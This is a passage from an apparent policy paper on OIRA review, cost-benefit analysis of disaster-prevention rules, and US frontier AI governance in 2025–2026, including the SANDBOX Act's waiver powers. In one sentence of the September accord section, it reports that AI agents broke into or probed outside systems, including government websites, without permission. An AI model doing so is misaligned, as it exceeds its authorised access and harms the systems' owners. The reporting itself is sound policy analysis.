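or about 1 in 1.6 million a year over 40 years, ignoring discounting. An NRC study of one plant had put the chance that a severe earthquake would cause a release from the pool at about 1 in 10 million a year. Even with the critics' damage estimate, that earthquake alone would not justify moving the fuel. The chance of an attack could easily make the difference, and the NRC had left it out.

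DHS and the NRC both faced a risk of terrorism that nobody could measure. DHS calculated how many attacks a rule would have to stop, while the NRC in effect treated the number of attacks as zero in its analysis. The NRC had a fair reason not to count every conceivable plot, because it handles attacks through separate security requirements.

Cost-benefit analysis can therefore block a safeguard even when OIRA is not involved. The NRC may have had other reasons too, since the industry opposed both measures and the commissioners are political appointees.

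### Comparing the cases

The ratings for public attention in this table are rough judgments about the time of the decision.

| Rule | Benefits in money | Public attention | Command from Congress | Outside reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot rest, passenger flights | Close to costs | High | Yes | OIRA | Adopted |
| Pilot rest, cargo flights | Far below costs | Low | Yes, but scope disputed | OIRA | Exempted |
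| Ammonium nitrate | Break-even only | Moderate | Yes | OIRA | Never finished |
| Border documents | Break-even, plus shorter waits | High | Yes | OIRA | Adopted |
| Airport scanners | Break-even only | High | No | OIRA | Adopted |
| Train control | About 5% of costs | High | Yes, in detail | OIRA | Adopted, years late |
| Oil-train brakes | Above costs, then below | High, then lower | To repeal if costs exceeded benefits | OIRA | Repealed |
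| Filtered vents | Below costs | High, then lower | No | None | Declined |
| Moving spent fuel | Below costs, without attacks | Low | No | None | Declined |

Public attention predicts the results better than quantification does. All four adopted rules received a lot of public attention, and two of them had no estimate of how much terrorism they would prevent. But this pattern is partly circular, because people easily remember a danger as prominent when the government acted on it.

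Who paid for each rule may explain the results about as well. TSA bore over 98% of the cost of the scanners, and travelers bore much of the cost of the border rule. Neither was well placed to lobby OIRA. Cargo airlines, fertilizer dealers, oil shippers and nuclear utilities had much more reason to organize, and none ended up subject to the full safeguard. Railroads had to install train control anyway, but Congress had left the agency almost no choice.

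Nine outcomes are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. They also cannot show how often rules against rare disasters fail, because the cases were picked for their different results and do not represent such rules in general. They do show that a rule can survive OIRA review without a measured benefit, that a safeguard can fail without OIRA's involvement, and that an order from Congress does not guarantee that an agency will finish a rule.

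### How frontier AI differs

All of these rules followed a disaster or an attack that people could picture. DHS used the death toll and repair costs from the Oklahoma City bombing in its break-even analysis. The Commerce Department would have no such event to cite and would have to win public support before a catastrophe, whereas most of the rules above gained support afterward.

The size of the possible harm makes the AI rule easier to justify. Cargo pilots lost their protection because each crash would kill few people, but a reviewer could hardly argue that an AI-assisted biological attack would kill so few.

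Slow rulemaking would do more damage in AI than in these earlier cases, because a fixed test for AI models goes out of date quickly. The chemistry of ammonium nitrate hasn't changed, so DHS could probably revive its 2011 proposal with modest changes. Railroads could take 12 years to install train control because trains still ran on the same tracks when they finished.

An AI rule would be easier to enforce than one that covers tens of thousands of farms, because it would apply to only a small number of companies. But a few large companies with a lot at stake can also organize more easily than a scattered industry. FedEx and UPS, for example, were among the cargo airlines that lobbied OIRA. AI developers would be in a similar position, except that some might support a testing rule that their competitors also had to follow.

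## What the White House has done to frontier AI safety measures

The President's wishes may affect the fate of a frontier AI rule more than its cost-benefit analysis does. An administration that wants a strict rule can usually get it past OIRA, whose head the President can fire, and one that dislikes the rule can drop it regardless of the analysis. The record of other rules made this a reasonable forecast in 2024. Cecot and Hahn (2020) examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 quantified at least some costs and some benefits, so reviewers often had few figures to dispute. Courts have not always required such figures. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule on financial data with unquantified benefits because "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable".

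Cost caps also seem to have had a fairly small effect in Trump's first term, when agencies had to repeal two rules for each new one. Three of the five agencies GAO later asked said they had not needed to postpone any rules, although the Coast Guard set aside 13 projects. A ten-for-one requirement is much harder to meet, so it may stop more rules.

The forecast about cost-benefit analysis has held up so far. No federal frontier AI measure is known to have failed because its costs exceeded its benefits. But the forecast assumed that the government would regulate AI through rules, and since 2025 the White House has mostly used orders, requests and voluntary agreements, which OIRA does not normally review.

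### A reporting rule that ran out of time

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule for companies planning to train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations (Federal Register, 2024). These companies would notify the bureau each quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. The questions would cover how the company protects the model from theft and what its own safety tests had found, including tests of whether the model makes biological weapons easier to obtain. The proposal is the closest real counterpart to the imaginary testing rule, but it was much milder because it required no tests and held up no releases.

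The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. At $200 an hour, that would be $1 million a year. If the information helped officials prevent a disaster that would kill 100,000 people, the rule would break even by cutting the annual probability by

$$\frac{\$1 \text{ million}}{100{,}000 \times \$13 \text{ million}} = \frac{1}{1.3 \text{ million}}$$

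The notice contains no calculation like this and no dollar estimate of the benefits. It labels the rule "significant" under the 1993 order, so the proposal almost certainly went through OIRA. The rule presumably got that label because it was novel, since its cost was only about 0.5% of the $200 million threshold then in force. OIRA allowed the proposal to be published, though the notice does not show what changed during review.

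The bureau seems never to have finished the rule. Comments closed on October 11, 2024, 101 days before Donald Trump's inauguration. A final version would have needed a second OIRA review of up to 90 days, which could have left the bureau only 11 days to answer the comments. Central review may therefore have helped keep the bureau from finishing before the inauguration, but OIRA could have worked faster, and the proposal had appeared more than ten months after Joe Biden ordered it. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and he could have had a finished rule repealed too.

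The government got its first answers without the rule, through a mandatory survey the bureau sent developers in January 2024, eight months before it proposed the rule.

### Two attempts to control AI chips

Biden's last major AI rule, published on January 15, 2025, set worldwide limits on exports of advanced AI chips. It would also have created an export-control category for model weights, according to a Harvard Law Review blog essay. The rule was partly about competition with China, but limiting who can train or obtain the most capable models is also a safety measure. OIRA probably reviewed the rule, because the 1993 order covers export rules for non-defense goods.

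In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The formal repeal was slower. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes a later government agenda of planned rules, where the bureau still "intends to rescind portions" of Biden's changes. If an agency stops enforcing a rule without drafting anything, OIRA has nothing to review.

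The bureau sent OIRA a replacement on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13. Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, describes a document under which foreign countries might have had to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees to receive 200,000 chips or more. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the draft would have required American approval for chip exports worldwide. OIRA's website listed no reason for the withdrawal. An official told Freifeld that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft".

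This is the only frontier AI measure known to have stopped during OIRA review, and it is unclear whether stopping it weakened anything. The agenda had promised a "more streamlined" system than Biden's, but the bureau was no longer enforcing Biden's rule, so requiring permits worldwide would have been stricter than the controls in force. It is also unclear who wanted the draft withdrawn. In two weeks, another department could have objected, or the White House could have changed its mind after the press obtained the document.

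### Ninety days become thirty

In spring 2026, the White House was preparing an executive order on government access to new models before their release. The administration had already dropped the idea of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves drugs before companies can sell them. Tech Policy Press reports that officials rewrote the draft order to forbid mandatory licensing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still his adviser, remained worried that voluntary reviews would one day become mandatory.

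Trump planned to sign the order on May 21, with technology executives around him. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had all spoken to Trump since the previous night. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump said the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Poor attendance may be another explanation. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* mentions reports that the top chief executives could not come and would have sent deputies.

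Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days late. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, both call it nearly identical to the earlier draft, which is true of the wording. In both the leaked draft and the final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Both also state that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. The one change that matters cut the period for which developers could give the government access before releasing a model to other trusted partners from up to 90 days to up to 30.

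That change cut the maximum access period by two-thirds, though software of the kind Haeder and Yackee used would score it at almost zero. Whether the cut did any harm is less clear. Participation was voluntary and the periods were maximums in both versions, so the cut did not release any developer from a duty. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but accept that 90 days is a real burden for a company in a race, citing one analyst's observation that companies had recently released six models in about that time. On Epoch AI's trend, the best models gain about 3.5 index points in 90 days and 1.2 in 30. If testers can find the serious problems within a month, the shorter period is better. The order does not explain how either figure was chosen.

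The order's measures may be voluntary more because of legal limits than because of lobbying. Just Security argues that the administration could not have required licenses without a statute authorizing them, and the order cites none. Congress would have had to pass a law to create an FDA for AI.

OIRA had no part in any of this, because the 1993 order covers agencies' rules and the President is not an agency. OMB clears draft executive orders under a separate order from 1962, but it doesn't apply a cost-benefit test to them. If Musk and Zuckerberg had called OIRA about an agency's draft rule, OIRA would have had to disclose their names and the date. Their conversations with the President became public only because people talked to reporters.

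### The same White House restricts two companies' models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model. Brennan Center (2026) calls the ban "chaotic". An article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), reports that the Commerce Department imposed the ban through an export-control directive and that Anthropic took both Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 offline.

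Then, on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). 高 adds that officials approved users one by one.

These two episodes are the best evidence against the idea that White House control only loosens safeguards. The hypothetical testing rule would only delay a release, whereas in June the government took a product away from customers who were already using it because it feared misuse. No agency had calculated what those customers would lose.

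The ban on Fable 5 was still rather poor safety policy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that it apparently followed a message from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, with no formal test or agreed threshold. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, in a dispute over military use of its models, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were acting out of concern for safety or out of a grudge. The Harvard Law Review essay finds export law a strained basis for such a ban. Listing the models themselves as controlled items would have given the 2026 ban a better legal basis, but the bureau had eliminated the category for model weights in 2025 when it rescinded Biden's chip rule.

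OIRA had no role here either, because a directive to one company is not a rule and a request to OpenAI is not binding. Central review might have narrowed the ban on Fable 5. Whether that would have weakened a justified precaution or corrected an excessive one depends on how dangerous the model was, which the public could not judge.

### A framework the public cannot read

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework for access to new models. On August 3 a White House official said it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Representatives of more than ten AI companies read it at the White House the next day. 高 reports that those present were still discussing whether to meet again, so the framework may not have been finished.

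*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a strange gap in a system for checking models before release, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. The exemption is easier to defend if open models trail the best closed ones, since officials will usually have tested a more capable closed model first. But a closed model's safeguards do not restrict an open model with the same abilities.

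CBS News found the framework still unpublished on September 10. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a left-right coalition that wanted it released, and notes that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether companies may also share them with foreign governments for testing.

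Policy groups that agree on little else doubt that the framework is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls it voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group much friendlier to the technology industry, had already made a similar argument about the June order, citing the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A company that has watched the government shut down a rival's product within days will probably not refuse a request for early access. If so, the framework is stricter in practice than its text.

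OIRA does not appear to have reviewed the framework. The June order names the officials who design it or advise on it, and OMB is not among them, although other sections give OMB a role in protecting federal networks and finding grant money. Secrecy also makes any dilution impossible to measure, because researchers have neither the drafts nor the final version, which they would at least have for an ordinary published rule.

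### The September accord and what followed

In September several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including government websites. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Four subscribers to AI services responded by filing a proposed class action, arguing that companies that slow down together violate antitrust law. A binding rule would largely remove that legal risk, because each company would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with its competitors.

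On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a pledge called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. On paper, outside audits go further than anything in the 2024 reporting proposal. But the pledge is only "morally binding", so a company can stop complying without breaking the law, whereas the proposal would have been enforceable.

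The President's own position shifted considerably that autumn. In September he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and then, on September 19, promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. On October 4 he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

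These statements are compatible if "guardrails" means pledges and case-by-case intervention, the methods the administration has used. In early December 2026, there still appeared to be no federal rule requiring developers to test a frontier model before release.

### Bills that never reached a central reviewer

State bills don't go through OIRA review before a vote, so they offer a rough comparison. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Before passing the bill, legislators weakened it that August after objections from AI companies, removing a proposed state office for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that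 a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, protects employees who raise concerns, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require outside audits. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended maximums are $1 million and $3 million.

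In both states, a frontier AI bill lost some of its strictest provisions with no central reviewer involved. A governor's veto differs from central review because it is public and comes with a reason, but the pressure came from much the same companies. The states have also kept adding requirements. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors, according to Lau and colleagues. These laws partly make up for the loss of mandatory audits.

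Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws, and his executive order of December 11, 2025, seeks federal legislation that would override them. Morrison Foerster (2025) describes the order as a revision of a leaked draft that members of Congress, including Republicans, had opposed. It notes that the final order expressly limits the legislation it calls for. These changes suggest that political pressure can soften deregulatory measures too.

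In September 2026, Republicans in the US Senate blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The bills could still get an ordinary vote, so this is limited evidence of hostility. But it shows that a safeguard can stall before any agency has drafted anything for OIRA to delay.

### What is left for central review to explain

The table lists the federal measures in order. "Probably" and "almost certainly" mark inferences from the type of rule and the bureau's own label, which are weaker evidence than an entry in OIRA's log.

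| Measure | Form | Did OIRA review it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on large training runs, 2024 | Proposed rule | Almost certainly | Apparently never finished |
| Limits on AI chip exports, January 2025 | Rule | Probably | Unenforced from May 2025 |
| Replacement chip rule, February 2026 | Draft final rule | Yes | Withdrawn after 15 days |
| Access before release, June 2026 | Executive order | No | Signed, with 90 days cut to 30 |
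| Ban on foreign use of Fable 5, June 2026 | Directive to one company | No | Model taken offline |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Government pressure | No | OpenAI complied |
| Access framework, August 2026 | Unpublished agreement | Apparently not | Completed, open models exempt |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Pledge | No | Signed |

The three measures that went to OIRA all came to nothing, and the five others took effect in some form. This difference should not be blamed on OIRA, which let the first two through; both ended because a new President opposed them. The five others were also easier to adopt, since each was voluntary, applied to a single company or had no penalty attached. The withdrawn chip rule is the only possible case of weakening in review, and nobody has publicly explained the withdrawal.

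Politics explains more, but mostly after the fact. Trump postponed the June order, signed it less than two weeks later, and within another ten days his administration was taking a model away from its users. One can attribute each of these actions to the President's will, but his advisers disagreed about the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted it signed, while Sacks worked against it. The forecast that political will beats cost-benefit analysis was right, but too general to predict whether the limit would be 90 days, 30 days or none.

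Central review could have a larger effect by deterring agencies from proposing rules than through anything in the table. No agency appears to have proposed a rule on testing frontier models since 2024. An official considering one in 2026 would have had to meet the ten-for-one requirement and get the rule through OIRA, whereas a directive or private agreement avoids most of that work. But the official would also have lacked a clear statute and worked for a President who says he opposes robust regulation. Either obstacle would probably have stopped the rule, so the burden of central review may have made no difference.

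Separating OIRA's influence from the President's would require a case in which the President wants a binding AI safety rule and OIRA resists it. The closest case is the 2024 reporting proposal, which Biden had ordered. OIRA cleared it for publication, and the required second review was a problem mainly because little of his term was left.

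## Waiver and override powers meant to favour innovation

OIRA reviews rules before agencies issue them. Some members of Congress also want the White House to be able to waive existing rules for companies that work with AI. The main proposal is the *SANDBOX Act* (S. 2750), which Senator Ted Cruz introduced on September 10, 2025. It would create a regulatory sandbox, a program that temporarily exempts chosen companies from specific rules so that they can test products. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run the program and could overrule an agency that refused an exemption.

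### How a company would get a waiver

Almost any business could apply, from a frontier AI developer to an airline that schedules its crews with AI software. The bill covers products, business models and production methods that use AI "in whole or in part". The applicant must be subject to federal jurisdiction, and must either have a business incorporated or based in the United States or plan to set one up within 180 days of signing a waiver agreement.

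A company could ask for relief from nearly any general rule of any federal agency, along with related guidance and bulletins. The bill covers even rules that Congress expressly ordered an agency to write. The airline could therefore ask for relief from the limits on pilots' hours that Congress demanded after the Colgan Air crash, although the FAA would presumably refuse.

The applicant has to name each rule, explain why it needs relief and describe how its product would do at least one of five things: benefit consumers, make the company more efficient, expand economic opportunities, create jobs or advance AI. It must also explain why the benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce those risks. The application then goes through these steps:

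1. OSTP sends it to every agency whose rules are involved, within 14 days.
2. Each agency consults companies and technical experts, and decides within 90 days. It can request one extension of 30 days.
3. An agency that refuses has to explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm is, and why changes to the application would not solve the problem.
4. If an agency misses the deadline, the director must presume that it does not object, and may go ahead.
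5. A rejected applicant can appeal to the director, who has 60 days to decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses" the concerns the agency recorded. If it does, the director approves the waiver.
6. The waiver takes effect once the company signs an agreement with the director and the agency head on how it will limit the risks.

The standard in step 5 is narrow because the director compares the appeal with the agency's written reasons, so a danger that the agency left out of its record may not count. Step 6 could give the agency another chance to object, because the bill doesn't explain what happens if the agency head refuses to sign. But the President can fire most agency heads, so few would refuse for long.

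A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The director has to grant each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company is breaking its agreement. The agency has no formal role in renewals.

The company must report any harmful incident within 72 hours. However, the only ground the bill gives for revoking a waiver is that the company broke its agreement and failed to correct the problem within the time allowed, which is at least 30 days. If a company kept to its agreement and its product still turned out to be dangerous, the director would have no clear power to end the waiver before it came up for renewal.

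The director can also apply for a waiver without any company asking. If the agency refuses, the director writes a statement answering the agency's concerns and then, under the text as written, decides whether that statement is good enough. Once such a waiver is approved, any company can apply to use it. A program meant to test individual products could therefore suspend a rule for a whole industry.

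### Which dangers count, and what stays in force

The bill names three kinds of risk for agencies to weigh against the benefits: harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. It does not list national security. It defines a health and safety risk as one that is "likely to cause" injury, death or serious illness. A reader could take "likely" to exclude a very improbable catastrophe, a concern Winter and colleagues raised about the same word in OMB's instructions to analysts. An agency could argue that the bill means any serious risk, but the director would judge that argument on appeal.

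An agency that refuses a waiver must also state how likely the harm is. The Commerce Department would have to estimate that likelihood each time it refused to waive its hypothetical testing rule, even though there is no accepted figure.

The bill leaves several protections in place. The director can waive rules but not the statutes they are issued under. Consumers keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or a court order, and companies remain liable for crimes that the waiver does not name. The program does not cover state laws. The bill takes its definition of a rule from the Congressional Review Act, which excludes rules aimed at particular parties, so the director probably could not waive an order to a single company, such as the June 2026 directive on Claude Fable 5.

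### From a temporary waiver to repeal

Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. Congress could repeal any listed rule by joint resolution on a fast track. A committee in the chamber where the resolution started would have ten legislative days to consider it, after which members could bring it to the floor without the committee's approval. In the House, debate would last two hours. The bill prevents senators from blocking the start of debate, but it doesn't seem to limit the debate itself, so a filibuster might still be possible.

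This part of the bill goes well beyond testing, because the director can list any federal rule for repeal "for any reason", whether or not a company has ever had a waiver from it. The annual message must also explain why Congress should amend or repeal rules that agencies had refused to waive. OSTP could not repeal anything alone, since Congress would still have to vote and the President would have to sign.

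Safe operation during a waiver, like a short accident record, provides almost no evidence about whether a rule is needed to prevent rare disasters. If a rule prevents a disaster that would otherwise have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the director could waive it for ten years and still have a 99% chance of truthfully reporting safe operation.

### Status, and a second attempt in a cryptocurrency bill

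The SANDBOX Act seems not to have advanced. In late 2025, Congress.wiki (2025) listed no action after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. The bill was still under discussion in September 2026, when the Center for American Progress published a report attacking it. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

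A narrower version, in the U.S. Senate's *Clarity Act*, got further. The bill, which is long and mainly about cryptocurrency, would require six federal financial regulators to set up "AI Innovation Labs". Banks and other companies they regulate could ask to replace a regulation with their own plan for managing the risks of an AI project. The scheme resembles one in the U.S. House's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025). PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) describes cryptocurrency bills as increasingly used to advance AI policy.

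In some ways the labs would be riskier than the program in Cruz's SANDBOX Act. A regulator would have 120 days to decide on an application and could extend that by another 120. If it still had not decided, the application would take effect automatically, whereas under the SANDBOX Act the director would at least have to choose to go ahead. Annual reports on the labs could not name the companies involved.

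In other ways the CLARITY Act is more careful than the SANDBOX Act. A rejected company could revise its application but could not appeal to the White House. Applicants would have to explain why their project posed no systemic risk to the financial system and no risk to national security. A regulator could also ask a court to stop a project that put consumers in immediate danger or threatened national security. The SANDBOX Act has no equivalent, even though it would cover products far more dangerous than a bank's lending software.

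On September 15, 2026, Democrats and a handful of Republicans stopped the Senate from taking up the CLARITY Act (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The vote was 49 to 50 (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026). The motion concerned the whole bill, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators think of the AI labs. In mid-November, Daodu was still discussing whether the bill could pass before January (*Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026).

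### How the waiver powers differ from OIRA review

| | OIRA review | SANDBOX Act | CLARITY Act labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Before the agency issues a rule | After | After |
| Target | A whole rule | One company's duties, or any company's if the director applies | A financial company's duties |
| Mandate | Check that benefits justify costs and that the rule fits the President's priorities | Encourage AI products, jobs and economic opportunity | Let financial companies experiment with AI |
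| If nobody acts in time | The agency may publish the rule, under the 1993 order | The director presumes that the agency agrees | The waiver takes effect |
| Disclosure | Dates, meetings and, on request, some drafts | Names of waiver holders and program documents go to Congress | Combined findings without names |

All three procedures treat silence as consent. Under the 1993 order, a reviewer's silence lets a new safeguard proceed, while under the two bills an agency's silence can remove an existing one. Bolton and colleagues' findings on OIRA's staffing suggest that short-staffed agencies would miss more deadlines, so a budget cut could lead to waivers that no official had examined.

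The mandates also differ. OIRA must officially consider benefits as well as costs, and it has occasionally pressed an agency to do more. The SANDBOX program's stated goals are only economic and technological, although agencies must consider risks when deciding on applications.

Researchers have had trouble establishing whether OIRA's edits weaken or strengthen rules. Waivers would almost certainly loosen them, because no company would apply for a stricter rule. It is unclear how many waivers the director would grant, and how many of those would correct a bad rule rather than remove a useful one. OIRA's record can't be used to estimate either number, because OIRA does not decide on exemptions for individual companies.

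### Appeals in one direction

A company can appeal to the director if an agency denies its application, but nobody can appeal to the director if the agency approves one. Critics could argue that this alone makes the program less safe than leaving decisions to the agencies, and in some cases they would be right.

Suppose agencies receive 100 applications, of which 20 are unsafe. They deny 16 of the unsafe ones and wrongly approve four. They are also too cautious with the 80 safe ones, denying 24 and approving 56. All 40 rejected applicants appeal, and the director reverses 30% of the denials without being able to tell safe from unsafe. The number of unsafe approvals becomes

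$$4 + 0.3 \times 16 = 8.8$$

so it more than doubles. The director also approves about seven more safe products.

Now suppose the director is well informed and reverses half of the mistaken denials but only 5% of the correct ones. The number of reversals is about the same, at 12.8 instead of 12, but unsafe approvals rise only from 4 to 4.8. In the last two rows of the table, outsiders can also appeal against approvals, and they challenge every one. The uninformed director then reverses 30% of all decisions, and the informed one reverses half of the agencies' mistakes and 5% of their correct decisions.

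| | Unsafe products approved | Safe products approved |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies alone | 4 | 56 |
| Appeals from denials, uninformed director | 8.8 | 63.2 |
| Appeals from denials, informed director | 4.8 | 68 |
| Appeals both ways, uninformed director | 7.6 | 46.4 |
| Appeals both ways, informed director | 2.8 | 65.2 |

If agencies decide as they would have without appeals, one-way appeals can never reduce the number of unsafe approvals. Even a director who never makes a mistake leaves it at four. Two-way appeals can reduce it, but only if the director knows enough. With two-way appeals, an uninformed director still approves more unsafe products than the agencies would have alone, and blocks many good ones. The director's expertise therefore matters at least as much as whether appeals run both ways. OSTP is a small policy office, so on a technical question about a frontier model it would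 probably depend on the agency it was overruling or the company that was appealing.

The program can be worthwhile even if it leads to more unsafe approvals, because the extra safe products have value. The uninformed director adds 7.2 safe approvals and 4.8 unsafe ones, which is worthwhile if an unsafe approval does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a safe one does good. The limit for the informed director is 15 times. The harm from a flawed scheduling tool might well fall within both limits, but the harm from a model that helps somebody cause a pandemic would far exceed them, so even an informed director should rarely overrule a denial for such models.

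Missed deadlines make the result worse. If agencies fail to answer one application in ten, chosen at random, and the director lets them all through, there are 5.6 unsafe approvals before anyone appeals. The uninformed director then raises the number to about 9.9.

The example leaves out how agencies would adapt. Officials who expect the director to reverse them may stop writing long denials, and then the number of reversals would understate the program's effect, just as OIRA's return rate does. The example also leaves out the courts. The bill allows judicial review of agencies' written decisions, so an outsider could in principle sue over an approval. But the plaintiff would generally need to show a concrete injury, which is difficult before a catastrophe. The bill does not clearly allow the same review of the director's reversals, and a waiver that goes ahead because the agency missed its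 deadline may leave no written decision to challenge.

### The case for a waiver power

Cruz presented the bill as a way for developers to work without "outdated or inflexible federal rules", as the law firm Akin reports in *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* describes the bill as the first part of a "light-touch" approach. Some existing rules do seem poorly suited to AI. Lawfare cites complaints that many transport rules assume a human operator, and that 2011 guidance on banks' quantitative models could be applied to generative AI. An agency can take years to rewrite such rules, while a waiver could be in place within months.

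Another example in Lawfare is less convincing. The Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they rejected a credit application, since some AI models are hard to interpret. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires lenders to give reasons, so waiving the regulation would not remove the duty. Many customers would also consider the difficulty of interpreting a model a good reason not to use it. Lawfare adds that much of Cruz's case, including competition with China, is an argument for deregulating AI in general, not for sandboxes in particular.

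Supporters can make a better argument from officials' incentives. An official who approves a product that later hurts people gets the blame, but hardly anyone finds out when an official rejects a product that would have helped. Agencies will therefore tend to refuse too often, and allowing appeals from denials corrects that error. Bagley and Revesz make the opposite complaint about OIRA, that it checks for too much regulation and not for too little. The supporters' argument is reasonable where the likely harm is modest, but where the risks are catastrophic, it may be better to refuse too often than too rarely.

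A waiver can also produce evidence that would not exist if testing were banned. Companies would report on risks, incidents and benefits at least three times during each initial waiver. But they would write these reports themselves, and the bill doesn't require a comparison group. It also calls for studies or figures "demonstrating such benefits", which encourages companies to report the favorable results.

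### What existing sandboxes have shown

The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025), which calls for better-designed AI sandboxes, draws on the experience of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The regulator opened the best-known sandbox in 2016 and accepted 50 of the first 146 applications. Its own review a year later reported that about 90% of the companies in the first group that finished testing were going on to a wider launch. These results suggest that sandboxes help new companies reach the market, but they are much weaker evidence on safety, because the regulator chose the companies carefully and most tests were small.

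American agencies have also run trials without any White House override. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Upstart, a lender that uses machine learning, that it did not intend to take action against the company's lending model under fair lending rules. In return, Upstart shared its results. The company reported that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16% lower. Lending is a good subject for a trial because regulators can soon check thousands of decisions for differences in how people are treated.

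Drones are probably the best example of waivers leading to a better rule. The FAA at first barred small commercial drones from flying at night without a waiver, but it granted a great many. In 2021 it changed the rule to allow night flights if the pilot had extra training and the drone had anti-collision lights. The agency had already tried out these conditions, and no outside official had to force the change.

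Since 2024, Utah has let companies seek relief from state rules on AI. Its early agreements covered only a few products, including a mental health chatbot for teenagers, so they cannot show how often such relief leads to harm.

All of these programs dealt with fairly common harms of limited size. For example, an agency can stop a bad lending model and compensate its customers. None tested what happens when a company is exempted from a rule meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened, so their success is a poor guide to waivers for frontier AI.

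### "OIRA 2.0" and other objections

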